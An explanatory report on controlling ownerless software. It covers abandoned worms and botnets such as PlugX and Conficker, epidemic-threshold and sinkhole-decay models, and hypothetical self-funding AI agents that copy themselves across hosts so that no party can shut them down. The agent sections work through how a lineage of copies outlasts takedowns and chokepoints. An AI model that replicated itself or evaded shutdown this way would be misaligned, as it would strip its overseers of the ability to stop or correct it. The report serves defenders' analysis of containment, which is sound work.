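# Controlling autonomous software that persists and acts after its creators are gone

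## What ownerless software is and the two ways of controlling it

In September 2023, two researchers at the security company Sekoia paid $7 for control of an abandoned server address. PlugX, a spying program that copies itself between computers on USB sticks, had once got its commands from that address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that infected machines at 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses a day were still trying to get commands from it.

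PlugX had become ownerless software, meaning running software that no living, reachable person directs and that the authorities cannot compel anyone to shut down. The missing person may be the developer, who wrote the software or trained the model behind it, or the operator, who launched and directed it. The developer and operator are often the same person. Each infected computer still had an owner who could wipe it, but nobody was left who could stop all the copies of PlugX at once.

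Ownerless software can get a new owner. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who acquires the server address of a supposedly dead network of infected machines can send those machines any command. A criminal could have become the new operator of PlugX this way for $7.

### How the human drops out

If an operator dies or loses the cryptographic key (a long secret number) that the software accepts as proof of authority, the software keeps running under its last instructions. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design work about an invented standard for bequeathing AI agents, points out that nothing on a blockchain marks the change, because keys still work after their holders die and a dead owner's account looks the same as a sleeping owner's. But a court can still question and punish a living operator who has lost a key, even if that person can no longer stop the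 software.

When software is abandoned, someone might still be able to act but has stopped trying. Sekoia guesses that PlugX's operators abandoned it because it had spread to more machines than they could manage from one server, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. A group can also abandon software without any member deciding to. Hu and Fangting give the example of an online organisation governed by member vote in which, after a while, hardly anyone votes.

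Arrest differs from the other cases because the police know exactly where the person is. The software becomes ownerless only if the prisoner cannot or will not stop it. For example, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how the FBI and foreign police forces arrested several people in 2011 over a fake-antivirus scheme that had used Conficker, a program that spread through Windows computers from late 2008. By then, defenders had largely cut the infected machines off from their operators, so the suspects could do little to stop the program.

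Finally, a developer can give up control on purpose, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls "launch-and-detach". One method is to publish a program and then give up the power to change it, as the developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash did with its core contracts in 2020. Another is to run the software inside a sealed part of a processor that generates its own keys, so that even the person who installed the software cannot read them or sign in its place. The paper lists protecting income from account suspensions, open-ended experimentation, ideology and malice as motives. Whatever the motive, the developer makes the decision while still within reach of the law, unlike an operator who loses control by dying.

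### Persisting, spreading and choosing

Discussions of "unstoppable" software tend to conflate three properties. Software persists if it keeps running, or stays ready to run, with nobody tending it. It spreads if it copies itself to other machines. It chooses if it selects actions its developer did not specify in advance. Even careful definitions blur these properties. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as, roughly, an AI agent that earns its running costs and can restart itself elsewhere without human help. Part of their definition is "persistence", which they use to cover replication as well.

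A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Code-Red, released in July 2001, tried internet addresses at random. When it reached a computer running Microsoft's web server with a particular flaw, it used the flaw to install itself, and the new copy began trying addresses too. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes worms from viruses by their ability to spread without human help. PlugX is a borderline case by that test, since somebody has to carry the USB stick and click on a disguised shortcut. It is still usually called a worm, and its need for human help affects how fast it spreads more than how it can be controlled. Worms spread by definition, and they persist as long as infected machines stay in use. They do not make choices, however; Code-Red's targets varied at random, but every copy followed the same instructions.

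Many worms also build a botnet, a set of infected machines that take orders from a common source, the command server. A fixed address is easy to block, so Conficker's early versions calculated 250 new web addresses every day and tried them all. The attackers needed to register only one of these, so the defenders had to get hold of all 250. They turned the addresses they obtained into a sinkhole. Shadowserver, an organisation that passes infection data to network operators, describes the technique in its guide *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022). Defenders take over a resource that the attackers used for control, typically a domain name, and redirect it to a harmless server. The infected machines keep contacting this server, which records the address and time of each call and sends no criminal orders back.

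A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger of which thousands of independent computers each keep a copy. It runs when somebody calls it, and might, for example, hold deposits and release them when a caller supplies the right proof. Some contracts give their developer a key for making changes, but immutable ones do not. An immutable contract is harder to get rid of than any worm, because it lasts as long as anyone keeps the chain running, but it does nothing between calls. It applies fixed rules and relies on the network to copy it to new machines.

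Spending money on a blockchain requires a crypto wallet, which is essentially another secret key. Whoever holds the key controls the funds. A bank account belongs to a verified person, but a program can hold a wallet key as easily as a human can. According to Qu and colleagues, this is why software could pay its own bills.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents are usually built. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, sends the model a prompt, turns its answer into an action such as opening a web page or running code, and feeds the result back for the next step. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when its goal and surroundings are more complex, when it plans more independently,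 and when it acts more directly.

So an agent makes choices, unlike the other two. Its persistence is more fragile, because it runs only while somebody, possibly the agent itself from its own wallet, pays for computing and for access to the model. Hu and Fangting add that an agent on a blockchain with an empty wallet is only frozen, since any stranger can top it up years later. Spreading is harder still, because the agent has to obtain another machine and move its code, memory and keys there. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the agent can copy its scaffolding but not its model, and the developer can refuse it service. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, removes that dependence. An agent could in principle have all three properties at once, though Qu and colleagues accepted in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed.

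### Sanctions on people

A sanction is any legal penalty aimed at a person or entity, from a fine or prison sentence to an asset freeze. It can affect software by deterring a developer, who may never release the program or may release it with an off switch. It can also incapacitate a person by locking them up or blocking their money. An OFAC designation, for example, is a listing by the US Treasury's sanctions office that blocks property and forbids dealings with it. Finally, a sanction can compel somebody to stop the software by threatening a penalty until they do.

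Compulsion has the most demanding conditions, because the authorities must find a person who still has control of the software. It fails if the operator is dead, or is alive but has thrown away the key, in which case jailing them for contempt would change nothing about the software. Incapacitation also requires a person, and it helps only where the software relies on that person's continuing work, such as paying for servers, fixing faults or sending new orders.

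Liability can deter people from launching persistent agents even if nobody can stop the agents later. Qu and colleagues object that this deterrence assumes an identifiable owner who remains accountable throughout. It does require someone identifiable, but a developer who expects to be arrested is deterred on the day of release, even if the software will be unstoppable a year later. Their stronger point is that liability fails to deter anonymous developers, and those who act from ideology or malice when deployment is cheap. Toner and colleagues similarly note that lawsuits for damages mostly provide a remedy after the harm but can also set expectations that discourage bad conduct. Once software is running without an owner, liability can deter only future developers.

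### Technical containment of the code

Technical containment acts on the software itself, or on the machines, networks and services it needs. It doesn't require a culprit, but it does require access to the code or to something the code depends on, and often a legal power as well. For example, a court can order that a botnet's domain names be handed to defenders. This is technical containment rather than a sanction because the order works by cutting off the infected machines, and would work just as well if the operator were dead.

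Moore and colleagues divided defences against worms into prevention (reducing the number of vulnerable machines), treatment (repairing and disinfecting machines) and containment in a narrower sense (blocking traffic between infected and healthy machines). Defenders can block traffic by sender, using a list of infected addresses that needs constant updating, or by content, using a filter that recognises the worm's code. One content filter can block any number of copies if they all look alike, but an agent that can choose to rewrite its methods may not have a stable pattern to match. Both kinds of filter must also be placed on the network paths the software travels along.

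Cutting off orders requires less access, because it involves controlling only the addresses that the infected machines contact, but it leaves the program in place. Asghari and colleagues warn that the attackers could find a way to reconnect to these machines, and that others could reinfect them in the meantime. The method doesn't work against an immutable contract, because the contract takes no orders from a command server.

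Removing the copies would solve the problem, and machine owners can do this with antivirus software if they know they have a problem. Deleting malicious software from other people's machines over the network requires a channel for commands that the software will execute. PlugX happened to include a self-deletion command that anyone holding the server address could send. Sekoia left the decision whether to send it to national authorities because altering strangers' computers has legal implications. A blockchain offers no comparable channel. In 2016, participants in the Ethereum network had to push through a disputed change to the rules of the entire chain to halt one contract, an investment fund called The DAO.

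The other way to control ownerless software is to deny it resources at a chokepoint, a service it depends on whose provider can refuse it. For ownerless agents on a blockchain, Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the services around them: websites that stop listing them, companies that issue dollar-linked tokens and can freeze them, and suppliers of outside data that refuse to serve them. Qu and colleagues propose watching for unusual automated purchases of computing, adding costs to fully automated participation in markets, and checking for a human at sensitive points. They doubt these measures could ever stop every agent, since an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries, and they conclude that central control can make such agents less common but can't eliminate them. Keeping them rare would be a considerable success for most purposes of control, though Qu and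 colleagues argue that a few agents that are hard to shut down could still do harm out of proportion to their number.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models and simulations can establish what a defence would have to achieve, given assumptions about how the software behaves. Moore and colleagues ran at least 100 simulated outbreaks for each setting and judged defences by the 95th percentile of machines infected, because a worm that finds vulnerable machines early by luck spreads much faster than average. Such results give minimum requirements for a defence but do not predict the course of a particular outbreak.

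Sinkhole logs record what happened to real software over years. Logs of abandoned worms are especially useful because there are no new attacks to account for. Conficker's attackers were gone, so Asghari and colleagues could interpret a fall in infections mainly as clean-up. However, infection counts can be inaccurate because sinkholes record internet addresses, not machines. Many providers reassign addresses, so one infected computer can appear as several, and a count can be wrong by a factor of ten within days. Several computers that share an address can also appear as one.

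Court cases show whom judges will hold responsible and for what, and sometimes whether the defendant could have stopped the software. They are poor evidence on deterrence, because people the law deterred never appear in court. Studies that compare activity before and after arrests, sanctions and takedowns are better evidence, but researchers have to rule out the effects of other changes in the same weeks and the possibility that users moved to another service.

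The record for AI agents is short. Laboratory experiments can test whether a model can copy itself to another machine under stated conditions, but success on a test network does not show whether the copy could cover its own costs or survive against defenders outside. Observations of agents in use are somewhat more realistic, but the sample is biased because researchers see the agents that announce themselves or leave public transactions, and an operator with something to hide will avoid both.

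## Mathematical models of when such software dies out

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, applied a standard model of infectious disease to computer viruses. In their model, machines infect one another at one rate, people clean them at another, and the infection lasts only if the first rate is higher. The model is a good starting point for ownerless software because it doesn't include an attacker. If an operator dies and neither rate changes, the model predicts the same outbreak as before.

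### The epidemic threshold

White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe the model in words. Every machine is either infected or clean. Each day an infected machine has some chance of passing the virus on, which in those days usually meant by floppy disk. This is the virus's birth rate, b. There is also some chance each day that somebody finds the infection and removes it, after which the machine can catch the virus again. This is the death rate, d. If i is the fraction of machines infected, then

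di/dt = b·i·(1 − i) − d·i

The first term is the rate of new infections, which includes (1 − i) because contact with a machine that already has the virus adds nothing. The second term is the rate of clean-ups. While the virus is rare, 1 − i is close to 1, so infections grow at a rate of about b − d. If b is greater than d, the outbreak grows until so many contacts are with already infected machines that the two terms balance, which happens at i = 1 − d/b. If b is less than d, the outbreak dies out. The epidemic threshold is b = d.

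With 1,000 machines, b = 0.5 and d = 0.2 a day, the infection levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 of the machines, or 600. Starting from one machine, it passes 300 after about three weeks and comes within 5% of 600 after a month. If defenders then triple the clean-up rate d to 0.6, infections halve in about two days. Getting from 600 down to a single machine still takes about 50 days, because when few machines are infected, infections fall at a rate of only d − b, or 10% a day.

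So defenders don't need to find every copy, but they do need to keep removing copies faster than the copies multiply. A one-off purge isn't enough, because it leaves the rates b and d unchanged. Something similar happened in 1992, when the press warned that the Michelangelo virus would wipe huge numbers of hard disks on 6 March. White and colleagues were tracking incidents across several hundred thousand PCs. Reports rose sharply in the two weeks before the date because more people were checking for viruses. They then ran below their earlier level for a few months before rising again, though in a complicated way.

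A fall in b can suppress a virus for longer. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started their computers from floppy disks and then kept using floppies. Once hard disks became standard, people rarely did this, and Brain nearly disappeared. It appeared only once in IBM's sample after 1990. Most of the decline came before IBM had good statistics, so the evidence is partly anecdotal. But White and colleagues conclude that changes in computing like this one, rather than anti-virus software, caused the big worldwide shifts in which viruses were common.

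The threshold might also explain why most viruses never spread widely. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, and attributed this partly to viruses being below the threshold. This is weaker evidence for the threshold than it seems, since a virus that nobody released would not appear in incidents either.

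The simple equation also treats every machine as equally well connected. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, model the actual connections instead. If β is the infection rate along a single link, the threshold clean-up rate becomes d = β·λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are linked. λ is never smaller than the average number of links per machine, and hubs can make it much larger. If one hub is linked to 100 machines that have no links among themselves, the average is about two links per machine but λ is 10, so defenders who worked from the average would aim for about a fifth of the clean-up rate they need. They could also just clean and protect the hub. Draief and Massoulie, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, derive the same threshold for machines that become immune after cleaning.

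Every outbreak on a finite network eventually ends, because there is always some chance that all the machines are clean at once, leaving nothing to restart the infection. But Van Mieghem and colleagues show that the wait can be far too long to observe. For the 1,000 machines above, with b = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the usual approximation gives a wait of more than 10^130 days.

### The half-life of an abandoned population

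If the software stops spreading, b is zero and the equation reduces to di/dt = −d·i, which has the solution i(t) = i(0)·e^(−dt). Half the infections are left when e^(−dt) = 1/2, so the half-life is ln 2 / d, or about 0.69 divided by the clean-up rate.

At a removal rate of d = 0.2 a day, the half-life is 3.5 days. But owners are slow to remove software that appears to be dead. If they clean or scrap 0.1% of infected machines a day, the half-life is 693 days, and 100,000 infected machines take about 31 years to fall to one.

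Abandonment alone does not reduce the spread rate b to zero. Code-Red needed no operator to spread, and PlugX still spreads through USB sticks. Spreading stops when the software runs out of vulnerable machines, or when it needs orders to spread and no longer receives them. If the software keeps spreading but b is below the removal rate d, the number of infections has a half-life of ln 2 / (d − b) once infections are rare. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.6 per day, the half-life is about seven days. If the same software stopped spreading, it would be just over one day.

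The assumption that d stays constant is doubtful, because the machines that people look after get cleaned first. If owners clean half of the infected machines at 1% a day and the other half at 0.1%, the initial rate of decline implies a half-life of 126 days. A year later, 36% of the infections remain, almost all on the neglected machines, and the half-life has risen to more than 500 days. Anyone who extrapolated from the first few months would expect the software to vanish years too early. Conficker's sinkhole logs provide a real decay curve to compare with this example.

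### How fast and how widely blocking has to act

Cleaning could not have stopped Code-Red. In the simulations by Moore and colleagues, 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible internet addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, and every infected machine tried ten addresses a second. At that rate, an infected machine finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes early in the outbreak, so b, the number of machines it infects per day, is about 72. In the real outbreak, most machines took sixteen days to be repaired. Even if owners had cleaned every machine within a day, b would have been 72 times too high for the worm to die out.

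This is why Moore and colleagues tested blocking instead. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. Blocking by address met this standard if every uninfected machine on the internet started ignoring an infected one within 20 minutes. This follows from the epidemic threshold, since each infection leaves less than one successor if defenders, on average, cut a machine off before it finds its first victim. Blocking by content allowed two hours, because defenders can block every copy once they have caught one.

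| Addresses tried per second | Who blocks, and how | Reaction time | Infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone, by address | Under 20 minutes | 1% or less |
| 10 | Everyone, by content | Under 2 hours | 1% or less |
| 10 | Three quarters of customer networks, by content | 2 hours | Over 25% |
| 10 | The 40 largest network providers, by content | 2 hours | Under 5% |
| 100 | Everyone, by address | 3 minutes | 10% |
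| 100 | Everyone, by content | 18 minutes | 10% |
| 100 | The 100 largest network providers, by content | Any | At least 18% |

The last row is the most discouraging, because the 100 largest providers carried more than 98% of the paths between vulnerable machines, and a fast worm still reached nearly a fifth of those machines over the remaining paths, even if the providers reacted in under a second. For a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second, content blocking had to start within two minutes even if everyone took part. The figures for content blocking also depend on all the copies looking alike. If every copy were different, content blocking would be no better than address blocking, and the two hours would shrink to 20 minutes.

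These figures describe worms on the internet of 2001, but the reasoning about reaction time also applies to slower software. An agent that copies itself every ten days gives defenders about ten days to shut down each instance, which is plenty of time for a person to read a complaint and close an account. Coverage could be harder to achieve, since nearly every company that might host the agent would have to act on complaints.

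### When a line of AI agents can sustain itself

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. The agent works without real-time human oversight. It earns and spends its own money. It can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down. It changes its behaviour when its surroundings change.

Their four levels add these properties one at a time:

- **Level 1** agents use tools over many steps, but a sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing. The sponsor can end the agent by stopping the process or revoking its credentials.
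- **Level 2** agents hold their own funds and cover their own costs, but they depend on a particular host or account.
- **Level 3** agents can rent new machines and pass on their keys, instructions and memory. What persists is now a lineage of instances, any one of which is expendable.
- **Level 4** agents can also revise their own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones.

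The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for control. A host can stop a Level 2 agent by closing one account, however much money the agent has. To stop a Level 3 agent, defenders have to act faster than the agent does.

Qu and colleagues state a condition for each of these two levels. A Level 2 agent's expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost, which is its total spending on running the model, outside tools, rented computing, transaction fees, and failed attempts. A Level 3 lineage must produce new instances faster than defenders take them down. This second condition is the epidemic threshold, with copies in place of infections.

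The paper treats the conditions separately, but both depend on the agent's finances. An agent that exactly breaks even meets the first condition but has no money left for copies, so its lineage fails the second as soon as anyone takes instances down. If a new instance costs K to set up, the lineage can afford to make copies at a rate of at most (revenue − operating cost) / K. For example, an agent that earns $12 a day, spends $10 and needs $20 to set up a copy can make 0.10 copies a day. If defenders take down 0.08 of its instances a day, the lineage grows. But if its operating cost rises by 40 cents, its surplus falls to $1.60 and its copying rate to 0.08, which leaves it at the threshold. So a 4% increase in operating cost could do as much as a 25% increase in takedowns. This supports using the economic frictions that Qu and colleagues propose against agents with thin margins, though they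 would have little effect on very profitable ones.

Even a lineage above the threshold can die out by bad luck while it is small. Take the same rates, 0.10 copies and 0.08 takedowns per instance per day, and call q the probability that the descendants of one instance all eventually disappear. The first thing to happen to this instance is a takedown with probability 0.08/0.18, or 4/9, and a copy with probability 5/9. After a takedown the lineage is gone. After a copy there are two instances, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

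q = 4/9 + (5/9)·q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 0.8, and the smaller one is correct when copying is faster than takedown. In that case, q is the takedown rate divided by the copying rate. A lineage that starts with one instance therefore dies out with probability 0.8, even though the average lineage grows. The probability that the lineages of ten independent instances all die out is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. For fifty instances, it is about 1 in 70,000.

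Defenders therefore do best to act before there are ten instances, and a developer who launches fifty at once skips the stage when the software is most likely to die out. If defenders can raise the takedown rate to 0.12, extinction becomes certain whatever the starting number. A lineage of ten instances then has about a 72% chance of dying out within 90 days and a 99.9% chance of dying out within a year.

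All of these rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real lineage. Qu and colleagues accept that there is little evidence yet of agents covering their costs for long. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say that researchers still need to work out which of these threats are realistic.

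### Cohen's theorem

Defenders have to recognise software before they can take it down, but no procedure can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses, whether by inspecting the code in advance or by watching it run. Cohen (1987) proved this in *Computer Viruses*, which defines a virus as a program that alters other programs to include a possibly modified copy of itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a detector could correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the answer is "virus", and infects another program if the answer is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

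Cohen's theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It allows detectors that make mistakes, and defenders can choose which mistakes to accept. A scanner that looks for known viruses will miss new ones, while a company that lets its computers run only approved programs will block many harmless ones. Both methods are still useful. Eight years after Cohen published his proof, White and colleagues found that anti-virus software could be remarkably effective inside an organisation.

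In the epidemic model, imperfect detection can be enough to make a virus die out. With b = 0.5, a scanner that catches 60% of infected machines each day puts the virus below the threshold. But this works only if the misses are random, so that a machine missed today will probably be caught tomorrow. If the scanner always misses one variant, that variant's death rate is zero, and it will spread as though there were no scanner.

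Defenders can also confine software without recognising it. Cohen observed that if A shares files with B, and B shares files with C, a virus can travel from A to C even if A and C never share files directly. If users are divided into groups with no flow of information between them, an infection can't leave the group it started in. Cohen considered such isolation the only provably safe policy at the time, but unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. He discussed a compromise in which the system counts how many times information has been shared and makes it unusable beyond a limit. The same trade-off applies to a self-funding agent. Inside a sealed network it can't earn money or rent machines, but it also can't do most of the jobs that people would want an agent for.

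### Adaptation, shared failures and defenders' budgets

All of the calculations above use fixed rates. A Level 4 agent might respond to takedowns by changing how it works, so that a takedown rate that was once sufficient would become too low. Fixed code like Code-Red can't do this. But Qu and colleagues point out that reliable self-modification is an unsolved problem. An agent's attempts to improve itself can break things that used to work, so adaptation could wipe out a lineage as well as save it. Defenders adapt too. Kephart and White proposed a "kill signal", in which finding one infected machine prompts a check of its neighbours. This concentrates the cleaning where the infection is, and they thought it might explain why so few machines in well-protected businesses were infected.

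The figure of 0.11 for ten instances also assumes that the instances survive or fail independently. In practice, ten copies of an agent might well use the same model provider, hosting company and wallet. Suppose an event that would stop them all, such as a provider banning the agent's model or an issuer freezing its tokens, has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each day. Then the lineage has at least a 52% chance of being gone within a year, however many instances it has, which is the strongest argument for acting at chokepoints.

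How much the copies share depends partly on what the developer wants. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the money. Each copy can have its own wallet, all copies can use one wallet that the developer set up, or each copy can keep a private wallet and pay a share of its surplus into a common one. They expect the second and third to appear first because those pay the developer. A developer who still controls a common wallet can cut off money to the copies that depend on it, and a court can order the developer to do so. If each copy also has a private wallet, seizing the common one takes away the developer's profit but doesn't stop the copies.

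Finally, the basic model assumes that defenders clean a fixed proportion of infected machines each day, but a limited staff can clean only so many. In the earlier example of 1,000 machines with b = 0.5, there are 500·i·(1 − i) new infections a day. If defenders can clean at most 100 machines a day, new infections exceed that capacity whenever between 276 and 724 machines are infected. Defenders eliminate the outbreak if they start before it reaches 276 machines, but if they start later, it settles at 724 and persists unless their capacity increases. With a capacity of 130 machines a day, they would eliminate it from any starting point, because new infections never exceed 125 a day.

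## Measurements and removals of abandoned worms

Conficker is the best test of these decay curves. The worm appeared on 21 November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. About 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Estimates of peak infections range from just over five million to 15 million machines.

### Cutting Conficker off from its authors

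The 250 addresses that Conficker calculated each day looked random, but every copy of a given version calculated the same list. Researchers took the code apart and worked out the formula, which let them list future addresses. Registering them all, day after day, was harder. In late 2008 the security company FireEye had tried registering the addresses used by Srizbi, a spam botnet. FireEye kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks before it ran short of money, and the operators then regained control of the infected machines.

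The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders, describes how they avoided the same problem. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, waived its registration fees. The three companies that controlled the five address endings used by the first version, such as .com, all took part. The Chinese authorities soon agreed to block the .cn addresses that the second version added. When Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group on 12 February 2009, the group had already registered every address for the next ten days.

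By holding the addresses, the group could receive connections from the infected machines but not command them. Conficker's creators had used encryption to stop anyone who registered an address from taking over the botnet, so defenders couldn't simply send a deletion command. Several people told the Rendon Group that a skilled team could probably get around this with considerable effort, and they worried that a hostile state might try.

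The defence also had to be almost perfect. On two days in March 2009, the group missed addresses because of mistakes in its lists, and some machines picked up a new version, known as C. Despite the group's efforts, the worm's authors moved nearly a million machines to this version.

Version C calculated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The change hurt the defenders less than it might seem, because each machine tried only 500 of those addresses. A machine with an earlier version tried all 250 of its daily addresses, so if the defenders failed to register even one, the worm's authors could reach every infected machine that was online. If each machine with version C picked its 500 at random, one missed address would reach about 1% of those machines that day, and the authors would need about 69 addresses to reach half.

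Defenders still had to persuade the organisations that run country-code domains to cooperate, and ICANN had only weeks to contact them. Some wanted a court order before they would block an address that somebody already owned. A few replied that the plan would break their national rules, but the vast majority cooperated. On 1 April 2009, the first day of the longer lists, the group blocked every address.

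However, version C could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, which registering domains could not prevent. A week later the worm's creators used this channel to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. They had set this update to delete itself on 3 May, leaving version C behind. Nobody has reported any orders from them since. In *Conficker*, Prince (2010) quotes Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure calling the worm a "headless botnet".

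Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed considered this a success for the working group. It is hard to know how much the blocking contributed, because the worm's creators don't seem to have tried very hard to regain control. The publicity may have scared them off, and the machine-to-machine channel was still open to them.

The blocking also caused problems. Conficker's formula sometimes produced an address that already had an owner. One address on the list for 13 March 2009 belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to a sinkhole to avoid connections from millions of infected machines. When the group couldn't verify that a site was legitimate, it had the site taken down, with no court or regulator overseeing the decision. It gave a few sites back after their owners complained. Several members described burnout, since they were volunteers with other jobs and had no agreed date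 for stopping.

### How fast the infections disappeared

Versions A and B kept spreading after their authors were cut off. A year after the worm appeared, they still occupied between 5 and 13 million machines, and clean-up was not visibly reducing the total. Version C could update existing infections but could not reach new machines. It fell from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, a half-life of roughly five months. The epidemic model predicts this kind of contrast when the spread rate b drops to zero, although the two groups of machines may have differed in other ways.

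Asghari and colleagues followed the decline for much longer, using sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. They first had to account for reassigned addresses. The logs contained 223 million different addresses for 2009 alone. German home customers typically got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep one for months. A weekly count of addresses would have made Germany look much worse than the Netherlands even if both had the same number of infected machines.

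They counted the different addresses seen in each hour and averaged the hourly counts. Few machines change address within an hour, so this removes most of the double counting. It misses machines that are switched off, but this matters little for measuring a rate of decline. If 30 of 100 infected machines are online in a typical hour, and a year later 19 of 63 are, both the hourly count and the true total have fallen by about 37%.

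The sinkhole also stopped working at times, once for several weeks, which looked like a sudden fall in infections. The researchers removed the 10% of weekly values that differed most from the surrounding two months. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind a single address, and Malaysia, where the counts fluctuated for months at a time. For the remaining 62 countries, they divided the hourly count by the number of broadband subscribers to compare large and small countries.

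They then fitted a curve with two parts to each country's figures. Before the peak, the number of infected machines follows

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where r is the growth rate, K is the level at which growth would stop and t0 is the midpoint of the growth. From the peak onwards, it follows

bots(t) = H·e^(−γ(t − tP))

where tP is the time of the peak, H is its height and γ is the weekly rate of decline.

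The researchers also tried standard epidemic models, but in some countries different combinations of infection and recovery rates fitted the data equally well. Their own curve avoids this problem by measuring only the net decline, which corresponds to the recovery rate minus the infection rate in the epidemic model. It therefore can't show how many new infections were still replacing the ones that owners removed.

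The curves fitted the data closely in all 62 countries, accounting for at least 95% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.95). Infections mostly peaked around the end of 2010, at between 0.01% and just over 1% of broadband subscribers. In the median country γ was 0.009, so infections fell by 37% a year and halved about every 77 weeks. They fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than half in the fastest. Nearly a million machines still had the worm at the end of the study, six years after Microsoft released the patch.

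Conficker declined more steadily than the population in the earlier example of well-kept and neglected machines. Its decline was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale until 2014. One possible reason is that careful owners had already patched or cleaned their machines before the peak, so most machines still infected when the decline began were neglected ones.

### What clean-up centres and arrests changed

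By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes against botnets. These generally collected data on infected machines, told internet providers which customers had them, and helped the customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries than elsewhere. Comparing the rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. With so few programmes to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support claims of a large one.

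Participants in the German and Dutch programmes told the researchers that they had passed Conficker data on to internet providers. The providers may have decided that a worm that nobody controlled wasn't worth much effort. Jisc (2014), which runs the network for British universities, made a similar decision that February and stopped its own monitoring for Conficker because the system produced only a handful of alerts a day. It still forwarded reports from other organisations. Two North American providers that did warn their customers found that some ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

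Conficker was still worth cleaning up because machines infected with it often have other problems. The researchers compared their Conficker logs with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses appeared in both. This figure is unreliable because addresses are reassigned, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Even 6% is a considerable overlap, given how few machines had either infection.

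Differences between countries in software piracy and general computing development together accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable version of Windows. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy, which also stops automatic cleaning. The finding concerns how far the worm spread, not how fast it declined, but it supports making security updates automatic and giving them to everyone, including people who haven't paid.

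In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so the worm's victims seem to have replaced their computers less often than other people did. Much of the apparent clean-up in the logs may be old computers going out of use. More encouragingly, Finland has had a system for notifying owners of infected computers since 2005 and consistently low infection rates, though one country isn't enough evidence that the system was the cause.

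The arrests of 2011 had no visible effect on the number of infected machines. Police made them over a $72 million fraud in which close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program for $50 to $100 each. Infections were already falling in most countries by the time of the arrests in the middle of the year, and the steady decline continued afterwards, as the epidemic model would predict. The arrests could still have prevented further frauds, which a count of infected machines would not show.

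### Conficker after the study

The latest worldwide estimate is that about 500,000 machines still had the worm in 2019. If infections had continued to fall by 37% a year from a million in September 2014, fewer than 100,000 would have been left. The decline may therefore have slowed as neglected machines came to make up most of those still infected. But the estimates use different methods, and one for mid-2015 was lower, at 400,000, so they can't be used to measure how much the decline slowed.

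Sinkholes also miss machines with no internet connection, and many of the remaining infections may be on such machines. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, report that Conficker is still spreading inside industrial networks. Both work for Dragos, which sells security services to industrial firms, so they see the sites that ask for help. At older sites they often find 10 to 70 different old infections. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examines a 2016 Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany. Carhart and Hoff attribute that infection to removable media such as USB sticks.

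Industrial firms keep control computers for decades, and some of these computers still run Windows XP or older systems. The firms may have only one or two chances a year to shut a process down for repairs, and their contracts with equipment makers can forbid changes to the software. Even after a successful clean-up, a contractor's laptop can bring the worm back the following week.

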